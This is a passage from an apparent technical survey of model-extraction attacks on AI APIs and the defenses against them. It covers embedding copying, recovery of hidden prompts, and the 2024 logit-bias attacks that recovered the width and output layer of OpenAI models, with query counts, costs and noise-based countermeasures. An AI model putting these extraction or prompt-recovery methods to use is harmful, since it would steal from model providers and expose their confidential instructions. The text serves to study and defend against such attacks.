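A later defense, *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023), tracks how much of the space of possible embeddings each account has covered and lowers the quality of the embeddings it returns as coverage grows. A shop that embeds its product descriptions gets vectors from a small region of that space, while someone copying the encoder needs vectors from all over it. To stop a copier from spreading the work over many accounts, B4B also transforms each account's vectors differently. Applying the same rotation to all of one account's vectors,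 for example, leaves the similarities between them unchanged but means they can't be compared directly with another account's.

In B4B's own experiments, copying became inefficient while legitimate users kept the quality they needed. Customers with broad needs are harder to distinguish from copiers. Tamber and colleagues copied OpenAI's and Cohere's encoders with ordinary web passages, and a company building a general search engine would send much the same texts. Giving each customer a separate transformation would also prevent customers from sharing vectors. For example, Cohere has published its embeddings of several research collections, and people with ordinary accounts would no longer be able to search them.

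Tamber and colleagues saw those published collections as free training data for copiers. They advised providers to stop revealing such details unnecessarily and to build encoders on a starting model that outsiders can't guess. This wouldn't lower search quality, but it would only make copying harder, not prevent it. Their copy of OpenAI's model came within six points of the original even though they couldn't identify its starting model.

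The most dependable protection for stored text is one customers can apply themselves. Morris and colleagues advise treating embeddings with the same precautions as the text itself, which means restricting who can read the database and deleting the vectors along with the documents. Search works as well as before, but a company can no longer consider text deleted while its embeddings remain.

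## 2023 to March 2024: log-probabilities and logit bias expose the last layer

Only the softmax comes after a language model's output matrix, so anyone who sees the scores for every token on enough prompts can work out the width of that last layer and most of its contents. This worried providers little while their APIs returned only a few scores. OpenAI's gave log-probabilities for at most five tokens, out of a vocabulary of about 100,000. Between November 2023 and March 2024, three research groups showed that logit bias could expose the scores the API left out.

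### Why the scores reveal the width

In the toy model with the tokens "tea", "coffee" and "soup", every set of logits is a multiple of (2, 1, −1). If we plot each set as a point, with one axis per token, all the points lie on a straight line through the origin. Changing the prompt only moves the point along this line.

Log-probabilities preserve this pattern, because the gap between any two tokens' log-probabilities equals the gap between their logits. In the toy model, the gap between coffee and soup is always twice the gap between tea and coffee. With an internal value of 0.5 the gaps are 1 and 0.5, and with a value of −1 they are −2 and −1. An outsider who noticed this over several prompts could conclude that a single number drives all three scores.

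Suppose the model's internal vector has two numbers instead of one, and the output matrix has a second column:

| Token | First column | Second column | Logit for the internal vector (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| coffee | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| soup | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The logits now fill a plane. They still can't take arbitrary values, because coffee's logit always equals the sum of the other two.

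The same holds at any size. Let *l* be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and *h* the hidden dimension, so that the output matrix **W** has *l* rows and *h* columns. Collect the logits for *n* prompts as the columns of a matrix **Q**, and the internal vectors for the same prompts as the columns of a matrix **H**. Then

**Q** = **W** · **H**, and so rank(**Q**) ≤ *h*.

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none is a mixture (a sum of multiples) of the others. Every column of **Q** is a mixture of the *h* columns of **W**, so at most *h* of them can be independent. Carlini and colleagues also show that the rank is exactly *h* if **W** and **H** both have rank *h*, which is very likely once the prompts outnumber the hidden dimension. The smallest LLaMA model has 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, so once 4,096 sets of logits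 are independent, every further set is a mixture of them.

Real models round their numbers, so that last set never matches a mixture perfectly. Researchers therefore look at singular values, which measure how far a collection of answers extends in each independent direction. Directions that the model uses have large singular values, and those that come only from rounding have tiny ones, with a sharp drop in between. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the number of large singular values grew with each new prompt until it stopped at 2,048.

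Researchers had known about this restriction for years as the softmax bottleneck. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) credits Yang and others with formalizing it. Their 2018 paper was about how the restriction limits prediction, because a model with this kind of last layer cannot produce every possible set of probabilities. The one-number toy model never makes "coffee" its most likely token, because "tea" is most likely for every positive internal value and "soup" for every negative one. Finlayson and colleagues point out that real models may also have such unreachable tokens, and that an outsider with enough answers from the model could find them without seeing the weights.

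### Why part of the output matrix stays unknown

The answers also show the plane, or higher-dimensional space, that the logits span. This only partly determines the output matrix, because many matrices span the same space.

Replacing the first column in the two-column example with the sum of both columns changes the rows to (2, 0) for tea, (2, 1) for coffee and (0, 1) for soup. If the rest of the network now produces the internal vector (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0.5, 1), the logits are still 1, 1.5 and 0.5. Keeping the first internal number and subtracting it from the second preserves the logits for every prompt, so a customer who sees only the logits cannot tell which version the provider is running.

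In general, for any invertible matrix **S** with *h* rows and *h* columns,

**W** · *g(p)* = (**W** · **S**) · (**S**⁻¹ · *g(p)*).

An outsider can therefore recover only **W** · **G**, where **G** is an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. Doubling the toy model's matrix while halving its internal values is the simplest case, with *h* = 1. For the smallest LLaMA model, **G** would contain about 16.8 million unknown numbers, compared with 131 million in **W**.

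Carlini and colleagues proved that asking a transformer more questions cannot remove the uncertainty, because somebody could alter the weights of the earlier layers to produce the changed internal vectors, and the altered model would answer every prompt identically. Most language models also normalize the internal vector just before the last layer, which fixes its length up to some learned scaling. They showed that in such models only rotations and reflections are guaranteed to leave the answers unchanged, so an outsider could in principle settle about half of the numbers in **G**. Their only efficient method, however, leaves all of **G** unknown.

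The missing numbers don't affect what the matrix shows about the vocabulary. If two tokens have nearly identical rows in **W**, their rows in **W** · **G** are also nearly identical. Someone attaching the recovered layer to the rest of the original network would need the missing numbers, but an outsider doesn't have the rest of the network.

### November 2023: hidden scores and hidden prompts

All of this requires complete sets of scores, which commercial APIs did not return. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) published the first way around that limit in *Language Model Inversion*. They were trying to recover hidden prompts, the instructions that a company places before a customer's text and does not show, rather than the weights. Morris had also led the work on recovering text from embeddings.

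They suspected that next-token probabilities preserve traces of all the text in the model's input. To check, they took 100 passages from Wikipedia, replaced one word near the beginning of each with a synonym, and compared the model's probabilities later in the passage. The likely tokens soon had almost the same probabilities in both versions, but small differences persisted among the unlikely tokens.

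The team then trained a second network to turn a complete set of probabilities back into the prompt. On a test set of instructions, it recovered 27% of the prompts to Meta's Llama-2 7B word for word, and 23% of those to the chat version. Twenty handwritten requests meant to make the model reveal its prompt recovered no prompts exactly on the chat version, but the best of them recovered 36.5% on the non-chat version, more than the network did. The network was less successful with prompts unlike its training material, recovering exactly about 10% of a set of coding requests and about 6% of a set of questions that people had put to an Anthropic model.

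More important for providers, the network's reconstructions were poor until it had almost all of the 32,000 probabilities, so an API that returned only the top five would have been well protected. But Morris and colleagues showed that logit bias can expose the hidden scores even when the API returns only text. They demonstrated this on their own copy of Llama-2, set up to behave like a commercial service. Finlayson and his co-authors later estimated that, for a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering each complete set of scores this way would take about 800,000 API calls.

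### March 2024: two teams reach the last layer

When an API returns log-probabilities and accepts a logit bias, a customer can reconstruct the missing scores with far fewer queries, because the customer knows exactly how much the bias changed them. Two teams independently combined this method with the rank argument and published their results in March 2024.

The larger team had thirteen members, most of them at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. Several had worked on earlier extraction attacks, including Tramèr, who led the 2016 study of prediction APIs, and Carlini and Jagielski, who helped compare networks to ciphers in 2020. Those attacks started at a network's first layer and moved toward the output. The new attack started at the output, which avoided the obstacles that had kept earlier attacks from working on language models. Carlini and colleagues note one close precedent from 2021,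 when Zanella-Béguelin and others extracted a private last layer from a model whose other layers were public.

In a blog post accompanying the paper, Carlini and colleagues say they had the idea in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realized it would work on commercial model APIs. They built a proof of concept in November and in December notified every vulnerable service they knew of. They also told several popular services that were not vulnerable, in case a variant of the method worked there. They then waited the standard 90 days so that the companies could act before the problem became public. Google changed its API to make it harder to use logit bias and log-probabilities together, OpenAI did the same on March 3, and the team then released the paper.

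The smaller team, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta at the University of Southern California, had been collecting data from OpenAI's API in February. They called the overlap "a remarkable case of simultaneous discovery". Carlini and colleagues saw it as a reason to publish, since malicious outsiders were likely to find such a simple method too.

Both papers used the same mathematics, but Carlini and colleagues spent much of theirs on defenses, while Finlayson and his co-authors were more interested in what customers could do with the information, such as identifying a model by the signature in its outputs. Finlayson's group saw no need for providers to change their practices.

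The episode fits the claim that outsiders will find a leak if the provider has not tested for it, though nobody outside OpenAI or Google knows what the companies had tested. The restriction on the logits had been in print since 2018 and both API features were documented, but nobody had considered them together.

### Checking the method on open models

Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on six open models, whose real dimensions anyone can look up.

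| Model | Real hidden dimension | Recovered dimension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

The error of 11 for GPT-2 Small came from a property of the model. The team examined the model's internal vectors for 10,000 prompts and found that, at its usual precision, they varied in only 757 directions. At higher precision all 768 directions appeared, but the last dozen or so were much weaker than the others. The method had measured how many dimensions the model used, which was fewer than the 768 in its design.

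The team attributes the error of 1 for Pythia-1.4B to the normalization step before the last layer. LayerNorm, one common type, subtracts the average of the internal vector from each of its numbers, which removes one dimension. RMSNorm, the other common type, doesn't. A version of the measurement that is sensitive to this lost dimension can therefore show which type a model uses, without any additional access. It correctly identified the type in the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models. It also gave the expected result for two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, whose GPT-3 design came almost entirely from GPT-2.

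The recovered output matrices were also accurate. After the researchers used each model's real matrix to find the best-fitting **G**, the typical remaining error per weight ranged from 0.00003 to 0.0006 across the six models, compared with about 0.02 for a matrix of random starting weights.

### Five OpenAI models, with permission

Carlini and colleagues list Google's PaLM-2 among the models whose APIs were vulnerable to the method, but they published results only for OpenAI models, because OpenAI was the only provider to give permission in advance. They tested five models that were available on January 1, 2024.

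| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Cost of recovering the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimated) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right. Finding a dimension costs less than recovering the matrix because it takes scores for only slightly more tokens than the model has hidden dimensions, whereas the matrix has a row for every token in the vocabulary. Even the inexpensive attacks took many queries. The team used up to 2 million queries to find ada's dimension and up to 20 million to recover its matrix. For each gpt-3.5-turbo model, it used up to 40 million queries to find the dimension and estimated that recovering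 the matrix would take up to 400 million.

The paper's summary puts the cost of extracting gpt-3.5-turbo's output matrix at under $2,000. That figure is for the cheaper "instruct" version, and the estimate for the chat version was four times as high. Carlini and colleagues also write at one point that both kinds of extraction worked on all five models, but their detailed results show a recovered matrix only for ada and babbage. They left out the other three to keep those weights secure.

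The typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. As with the open models, calculating this error required the real matrix. An attacker with only ordinary customer access would have obtained the same estimates of the weights but could not have checked them.

The two dimensions were less secret than the matrices. OpenAI's embedding models of the same names had already returned vectors of those lengths, so the dimensions were easy to guess, and the extraction confirmed them. The dimension of 1,536 for babbage-002 was new. Vectors from text-embedding-ada-002 have the same length, but that is not enough to show that the two models are related.

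The team published the first three dimensions because OpenAI had retired those models, so disclosure could do no harm. The team agreed to OpenAI's request not to publish the dimension of the gpt-3.5-turbo models, and deleted all the data from the experiments. The researchers later thought of a way to test which type of normalization gpt-3.5-turbo used, but they could not run the test without the deleted scores.

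The result changed some minds about whether extraction was practical. Carlini and colleagues wrote that most people, themselves included, had thought it impractical, because earlier exact methods needed unrealistic access and imitating a model generally cost at least as much as training one. The paper won a best paper award at ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference, according to the TWIML AI podcast episode *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model with Nicholas Carlini*.

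### An outside estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and his co-authors had not agreed to keep gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden dimension secret, and they published an estimate. They first tested their method on open Pythia models with hidden dimensions from 512 to 1,024, and each time the singular values dropped at the index matching the model's true hidden dimension. Between February 1 and 19, 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 complete sets of scores from version 0125 of gpt-3.5-turbo.

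This was harder than working with an open model because OpenAI's API sometimes gave different numbers for the same request. The researchers suspected that several copies of the model were running on slightly different hardware, and they had to work out which scores came from the same copy, which raised the cost. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, they estimated that collecting enough complete answers would cost about $410 in the ideal case, $2,724 with an API that switches among four copies, and $16,000 without log-probabilities. Carlini's team apparently did not get inconsistent scores, perhaps because it had access to a more stable version of the API.

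The singular values for gpt-3.5-turbo fell sharply between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Hidden dimensions are usually powers of two or sums of powers of two, so the two natural candidates were 4,096 (2¹²) and 4,608 (2¹² + 2⁹). Finlayson and his co-authors thought 4,096 more likely. They argued that errors in their own code or OpenAI's could only add spurious directions, so the measurement was an upper limit. About 504 corrupted answers would make a model with a width of 4,096 look like one with a width of 4,600.

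That explanation is possible, but it requires more than 8% of the collected answers to be faulty, each in its own way. The other candidate, 4,608, is within the measured range and requires no faulty answers. The main argument for 4,096 is that this width was common in other models. The figure that OpenAI confirmed to Carlini's team can't resolve the question, because it is secret and applies to other versions of the model.

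The estimate of the model's total size is weaker still. Finlayson and his co-authors reasoned that most known language models with a width of 4,096 have about 7 billion weights, so gpt-3.5-turbo probably did too. But the total also depends on the number of layers, which the output scores don't reveal. They noted an exception for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks of weights and use only a few of them for each token, and so can have far more weights than their width suggests. Earlier estimates of gpt-3.5-turbo's size, based on hearsay, had mostly been higher than 7 billion. The researchers also thought OpenAI might have changed the model's size over time, because its price had fallen.

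### What stayed hidden

Neither team recovered any layer other than the last. The rank argument works because the last layer is linear, so the logits for a sum of two internal vectors are the sum of their logits. Every earlier layer includes a nonlinear function, which breaks the argument. Suppose a layer receives a single number *x* and outputs max(0, *x*), max(0, −*x*) and max(0, *x* − 1). For *x* = 1, −1 and 2, the outputs are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), which are linearly independent. Counting dimensions would suggest that three numbers had gone into the layer, when there was only one. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to a second layer, and their answer to whether it could steal a whole model was "Probably not."

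The last layer is also of little use without the rest of the network, which remained secret. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the output matrix, but valued it as the first precise information anyone had extracted from the weights of a deployed commercial transformer. They left open whether such extraction threatens providers more than distillation already does.

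Finlayson and his co-authors agreed that a competitor would gain little from the width alone, because a model's quality also depends on its training data, human feedback and many engineering choices that the scores don't reveal. They also did not recover gpt-3.5-turbo's output matrix. They thought the most dangerous consequence might be that complete sets of scores would become cheaper to obtain. In the two-column toy model, anyone who knows that coffee's logit is the sum of the other two needs only two scores to know all three. Someone who has already mapped the space of gpt-3.5-turbo's outputs needs about 4,096 scores for each new prompt instead of 100,000, which makes a complete set about 25 times cheaper. Those complete sets could help train an imitation.

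Researchers have since studied theoretically whether complete scores could reveal more than the last layer. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* reports that a large table of log-probabilities, covering many possible multi-token continuations of many prompts, can be approximated fairly well by a table of low rank. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) proved that an efficient procedure can learn any model with this property if it can get complete log-probabilities for any text it chooses.

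The proof assumes that the approximation error shrinks as a high power of the rank, which is a closer match than has been measured in real models. On OLMo2-1b, a small open model, Golowich and colleagues found that the error shrank only in proportion to about 1/*d*^0.1, where *d* is the rank, so halving it would take a rank about 1,000 times larger. They also ran a simplified version of the procedure on a tiny model that writes children's stories. The copy's sentences were readable but odd, such as one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper". These results are far from a usable copy of a commercial model, even for a customer with unlimited access to scores that no provider returns.

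In March 2024, both teams' methods depended on logit bias, so services that had never offered it, such as Anthropic's, were not vulnerable to them. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes both methods as ineffective without logit bias, but finds that an outsider can still roughly estimate a model's width by other means.

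## 2024 to July 2026: restricting the features or adding noise

Google and OpenAI changed their APIs before the first of the two March 2024 papers came out. According to Carlini and colleagues, both companies restricted using log-probabilities and logit bias in the same request but still offered each feature separately. OpenAI had earlier restricted another pair of features in the same way.

### What OpenAI and Google changed

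OpenAI's API had an echo setting that repeated the customer's prompt in the response. Combined with log-probabilities, it returned a score for every token in the prompt, so one query revealed scores at many positions. Carlini and colleagues recount that OpenAI blocked the combination in 2023 but still allowed either setting alone. In the forum thread *Logprobs are missing from the Chat endpoints*, a customer wrote "We rely on this for a core use-case" and said that losing it would speed up a move to open-source models. OpenAI added log-probabilities to its chat interface on December 15, 2023, according to its *Changelog*, but only for the tokens the model generated.

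In March 2024 OpenAI stopped applying logit bias to the log-probabilities it returned. Suppose a customer of the toy model sets a bias of −100 on "tea". Before the change, the API would have returned the adjusted log-probabilities, −0.31 for coffee and −1.31 for soup. Afterward, the bias still kept "tea" out of the output, but the API returned the original values of −0.60 for tea, −1.10 for coffee and −2.10 for soup. Customers could therefore no longer use a large bias to bring a low-ranked token into the short list of scores.

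Some customers found out when their programs stopped working. In the thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, one customer's code had worked a month earlier, and a reply traced the problem to a change on March 3. A user in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* dated the change to March 4 and noticed that the API now offered the top 20 log-probabilities instead of the top 5. OpenAI's changelog has no entry between February 9 and March 14, 2024, although the company reportedly emailed some customers. Willison, in *Logan Kilpatrick (OpenAI)*, had quoted Kilpatrick, an OpenAI employee, as saying "The API does not just change without us telling you." Kilpatrick was answering complaints that the models had got worse, so he may not have meant settings like this one.

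Users mainly lost the ability to see the scores of labels they chose. A program that sorts headlines into ten categories may need the probabilities of all ten. In *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a customer asked for this, using OpenAI's example of sorting news into "Art" and "Sports". Another user replied that OpenAI was deliberately preventing it so that nobody could steal its models. The longer list of 20 makes up for some of the loss, but it still leaves out any label ranked 21st or lower.

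OpenAI still offers logit bias on supported chat models, according to its help page. The researchers say that Google restricted the combination, but they don't give the exact rule. In *We need a logit_bias parameter*, a thread on Google's developer forum about its later Gemini API, someone replied that they would pass the idea to the product team as a feature request.

### What the restriction left open

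Logit bias still changes which token the model writes, so an attacker can learn something about the hidden scores from the text alone. When log-probabilities responded to the bias, Carlini and colleagues' best method needed a quarter of a query per score. Without log-probabilities, their best method needed 3.7 queries per score, about 15 times as many, and the scores were slightly less precise. They estimated that extraction without log-probabilities would cost about ten times as much overall. At that rate, finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo's chat version would have cost about $8,000 instead of $800, and recovering its output matrix about $80,000 instead of $8,000.

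They also worked out a minimum. OpenAI let a customer bias at most 300 tokens in a request, so the token that comes back is effectively a choice among 300, which conveys at most log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits. If the scores are spread evenly over a range of *B*, finding one of them to within ε takes at least

log₂(*B*/ε) / log₂ 300 queries.

For a range of 100 and 18 bits of precision, this comes to about 3.0 queries, close to the 3.7 they achieved. Under these assumptions, no method of text-only extraction could be much cheaper than theirs, so the restriction is guaranteed to raise the cost of extraction roughly 12-fold. That increase is useful against a hobbyist but small for a company that spends millions on training.

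Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on this inefficiency. They warned that anyone who maps the space of a model's outputs can publish the map. Others can then get complete scores more cheaply without paying the initial cost, at least until the provider changes the last layer.

SSL vendors made a similar repair after 1998, when they merged their error messages but left timing differences that revealed the same bit. OpenAI's repair went further in one respect, because it removed the bias from the returned numbers entirely. Carlini and colleagues showed that a milder restriction would have failed. If an API returned only one log-probability and accepted only bias values of 0 and −1, the returned number would still depend on the bias, and the API would leak about one score per query, though with only about 6 bits of precision.

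### Removing the feature or redesigning the model

Removing logit bias would be the simplest defense, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover complete scores without it. But customers would lose more than the ability to ban words. Carlini and colleagues list research that uses logit bias to keep answers within a required form or to shift a model's style without retraining it. Since August 2024 OpenAI has offered Structured Outputs, which makes answers follow a format the customer supplies and so partly replaces logit bias for controlling form. The closest case in cryptography is the removal of RSA key exchange from TLS 1.3. Most users lost little from that change because a better substitute already existed, whereas logit bias has substitutes for only some of its uses.

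Carlini and colleagues also suggested replacing logit bias with a block-list, a list of tokens the model may not write. Customers could still ban words, but they could not raise a token's score or lower it by a chosen amount. After Spectre, processor makers similarly restricted the guessing of future instructions in particular places and kept it elsewhere.

A third possibility is to limit the number of biased requests per prompt. Extraction requires at least as many scores per prompt as the model has hidden dimensions (its width), so with five scores per request, a model with a width of 4,096 would be safe below about 819 requests. Few ordinary customers would reach that number. Carlini and colleagues explain that the limit would be hard for the provider to set and enforce. A limit chosen to fit the model would reveal its width, so the provider would have to base it on a larger or unrelated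 width. The provider would also have to record every customer's requests and, to stop one person from using many accounts, pool those records across customers, which creates a privacy risk. TLS's limit of one wrong guess per session failed in a similar way, because some programs resent the same password in new sessions, much as an extractor could open new accounts.

The remaining options change the model. The leak exists because the vocabulary is larger than the hidden dimension, so Carlini and colleagues considered splitting the last layer into two layers, with a nonlinear function between them and an intermediate dimension larger than the vocabulary. The second layer alone would then need more weights than the square of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is over 10 billion weights, more than the smallest LLaMA model has in total.

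Finlayson and colleagues also proposed using models that read and write single bytes instead of tokens. A byte has only 256 possible values, and the hidden dimension is in the hundreds or thousands, so the model's scores can take any combination of values and reveal nothing about the hidden dimension. Byte-level models also avoid other problems caused by splitting text into tokens. This is the most expensive of their proposals because a provider would have to train a new model. The designers of TLS made a similar change when they stopped repairing the old order of encryption and authentication and required ciphers that do both together, which took 16 years.

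Another change affects customers less, but it misleads the outsider without closing the leak. Carlini and colleagues added 256 artificial dimensions to the last layer of GPT-2 Small and fed them random numbers, with weights too small to affect the answers noticeably. The model then appeared to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768. However, they demonstrated this on only one small model, and fresh random numbers are vulnerable to the averaging that defeated random delays in timing attacks. An outsider can also still learn that the width is no more than 1,024.

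### Whether the leak should stay

Carlini and colleagues present these options as repairs to a flaw, whereas Finlayson and colleagues wanted to keep the leak for the customers' sake.

Their argument depends on which of a provider's changes alter the space of possible outputs. If the toy model's provider adds a hidden instruction to every prompt, the internal value changes, but the logits remain multiples of (2, 1, −1). If the provider retrains the last layer and its weights become (2, 1.2, −1), the logits move to a different line. A customer who has recorded both the logits and the line can tell the two cases apart.

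| What the customer observes | What probably happened |
|---|---|
| Same scores, same space | No update |
| Different scores, same space | A new hidden prompt, or retraining that left the last layer alone |
| The space has changed in a few directions | An inexpensive kind of retraining called LoRA, which adjusts weights in only a few directions |
| The space has changed completely | Full retraining |

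Finlayson and colleagues tested the idea on saved versions of Pythia-70M, a small open model whose developers published many stages of its training. Scores from one stage fitted only that stage's space, not those of the stages before or after it. They left a practical test for the third row of the table to future work. They also proposed using the method to catch companies that sell access to an open model whose license forbids commercial use. A match would be strong evidence, but a dishonest company could avoid one by retraining the model slightly.

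The space that an auditor uses as a model's signature also gives an attacker the model's hidden dimension, which is the number of dimensions in that space. A provider therefore cannot offer this kind of check and keep the hidden dimension secret. The choice depends on how much harm the disclosure does, and the two teams were closer on that than their recommendations suggest. Carlini and colleagues worried mainly about future attacks that might build on the last layer, and Finlayson and colleagues thought that cheaper access to complete scores only made known threats more efficient.

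The 2024 evidence favored Finlayson and colleagues' view of the size of the harm. But the provider bears the risk and controls the API, while customers get the benefits of auditing. The incentives were reversed after the BREACH attack on compressed web pages. Website operators kept compression because they gained from it directly and the secrets at risk belonged mostly to their users.

### Noise that averages out and noise that does not

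Adding noise to the scores would let a provider keep every feature. A model's own rounding errors are too small to serve as this noise. Carlini and colleagues recovered LLaMA 7B's hidden dimension with the same number of queries whether its weights were stored in 16, 8 or 4 bits.

Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues studied deliberate noise in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (July 2026). They worked mainly with Mistral-7B, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096. They gave the attacker complete logits for 10,000 short random prompts, more than any commercial API returns. The noise has to hide the sharp drop in the singular values after the 4,096th.

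How much noise this takes follows from a result known as Weyl's inequality. If **A** is the table of true logits and **E** the table of added noise, then for every singular value σᵢ,

|σᵢ(**A** + **E**) − σᵢ(**A**)| ≤ ‖**E**‖,

where ‖**E**‖ is the largest singular value of the noise. Noise can therefore hide the drop only if ‖**E**‖ is at least comparable to the smallest singular values that the model really uses. For independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation *s*, on *m* prompts and *n* tokens, ‖**E**‖ is about *s*(√*m* + √*n*). With 10,000 prompts, 32,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 1, that is about 279.

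The experiments showed the same threshold effect. For each prompt, Boyle and colleagues added a fixed amount to the scores of a randomly chosen half of the tokens. The drop stayed clear at 0.1, became a bend in the curve at 0.5, and disappeared at 1 and 2.

If the provider draws fresh noise for every request, an attacker can average it out by repeating the question. In a test with the largest of these amounts, 2, the defense broke down at around 40 copies, as the single-copy results would predict. Averaging 40 copies reduces the noise from 2 to 2 / √40, or about 0.32, which is between the amount that left the drop clear and the amount that left a bend. The attacker needs 400,000 complete sets of scores instead of 10,000, and customers get a different answer each time they repeat a request.

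Boyle and colleagues therefore made the noise depend on the prompt. They used a pseudorandom function, a cryptographic tool that turns an input and a secret key into numbers that look random to anyone without the key. The provider applies the function to the model's internal vector for each prompt and adds the resulting noise to the scores before choosing a token. Because the same input always produces the same numbers, repeating a prompt adds the same noise each time, and averaging the results doesn't remove it.

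Adding noise to a model's outputs resembles RSA blinding, except that an RSA server removes the random factor before it answers. The noise stays in the model's output, so the customer gets a less accurate result.

The keyed noise survived averaging up to 50 copies, the most that Boyle and colleagues tried. Repeating a prompt would have been pointless, so they averaged answers to different prompts, and the result is not directly comparable with their test of ordinary noise. They suspect that mixing prompts also blurred the model's own pattern, which would make the attack look weaker for reasons unrelated to the noise. They do not know whether the defense breaks at a higher number. Because 50 is only slightly beyond the point at which ordinary noise failed, this experiment is weaker evidence than the theoretical argument that repeating a prompt does not help the attacker.

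### Variants that failed

Boyle and colleagues also reported several kinds of noise that did not work, and the toy model helps explain why some of them failed. Adding the same fixed noise to every prompt's logits shifts the line of possible logits sideways but leaves it straight. Multiplying all of one prompt's logits by a random number only moves the point along the line, since three times (1, 0.5, −0.5) is still a multiple of (2, 1, −1). When the team multiplied Mistral's logits by random factors between 1 and 11, the model's answers became much worse, but its width was not obscured at all.

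Another variant kept the tokens in their original order to preserve the model's text. The team drew random noise and rearranged it so that the highest-scoring token received the largest value, the next token the second largest, and so on. The rearranged noise leaked the hidden dimension. Even when analyzed without any of the model's logits, it showed a signal at that dimension, because the model's internal vector determines the order.

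The defense also depends on the input to the pseudorandom function. The text-watermarking technique that the team adapted derives its noise from the last few tokens of the text. An attacker can control those tokens and so make many prompts share the same noise, which reduces the defense to fixed noise. Using the internal vector or a hash of the entire prompt as the input avoids this.

The last group of variants multiplies each logit by a random factor between 1 and 4, then applies the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ). Softplus keeps the tokens in order but breaks the linear structure of the logits. It gives no protection on its own because anyone can reverse it. The researchers also found ways around adding 1 to a random quarter of the scores afterward, or subtracting 1, though in one test they estimated the width as about 3,600 instead of 4,096. Only adding normally distributed noise after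 softplus withstood everything they tried.

### What keyed noise costs the customer

The team measured the quality of Mistral-7B's answers in several ways. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is according to a larger model, Llama-3-8B, so lower is better. The last two columns compare the probabilities before and after the change.

| Keyed noise | MMLU score | Perplexity | Probability shifted to other tokens | Overlap of the 50 likeliest tokens |
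|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 3.40 | 0% | 100% |
| Normal noise on a quarter of tokens | 55.3% | 3.58 | 14% | 85% |
| Normal noise on half of tokens | 53.7% | 3.74 | 23% | 76% |
| Adding 3 to a tenth of tokens | 44.8% | 6.43 | 47% | 51% |
| Softplus, then normal noise on a quarter of tokens | 56.6% | 3.37 | 50% | 94% |

All four kinds of noise hid the width from the attacks the team tried. Softplus moved half of the model's probability to different tokens, although it looks like the best of the four on MMLU, where it lost 1.2 points, and on perplexity, where it lost nothing. The shift probably happens because, after softplus, the final softmax gives each token a weight of 1 + eˣ, where *x* is its scaled logit, so even the least likely token has a weight of at least 1. In the toy model with a factor of 1, tea falls from 55% to 47% and soup rises from 12% to 20%. In a vocabulary of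 32,000, thousands of almost impossible tokens each gain a little probability.

This distortion barely affects the quality tests, because the team generated its text at a temperature of 0.1, where a model nearly always picks the most likely token. A customer who samples at a temperature of 1 would draw from the distorted probabilities. Log-probabilities would also be much less useful for measuring confidence, which is the main reason customers ask for them. For those customers, the plain normal noise in the second row is the better compromise, though it lowers the MMLU score by 2.5 points.

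The method seems to degrade smaller models more. Adding normally distributed noise to a quarter of tokens raised GPT-2's perplexity from 19.3 to 31.6, while adding 1 to a quarter of tokens raised it only to 20.6. The study tested no larger models. Other researchers have had little time to attack the method, and the training defense for small networks lasted only 14 months.

Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that the major providers had already removed the API queries used in the 2024 extraction. Keyed noise would therefore be most useful to a provider that wanted to bring back full log-probabilities or a bias that affects them. That provider would make every customer's answers slightly worse to give some customers better access to scores.

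### Watching for extraction

A provider can monitor for customers whose requests resemble an attack, without changing the API's answers. Carlini and colleagues suggested this as an alternative to prevention, and cited earlier detectors for model extraction and for inputs designed to fool a classifier. They also cited 2023 work by Feng and others showing that attackers can often evade such defenses, and concluded that any monitor would have to improve on the existing ones.

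Some extraction traffic should be easy to notice. The 2024 experiments took millions of queries, many of them very short prompts with unusual bias settings, which a customer running a chatbot has no reason to send. Microsoft also said the 1998 attack on SSL would be easy to notice, but it still issued a patch.

An attacker can make the requests look more ordinary, and there is a limit to what any monitor can do about that. Let *P* be the pattern of requests from ordinary customers and *Q* the pattern from an extractor. Whatever rule the monitor applies,

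Pr[alarm on *Q*] − Pr[alarm on *P*] ≤ *d*(*P*, *Q*),

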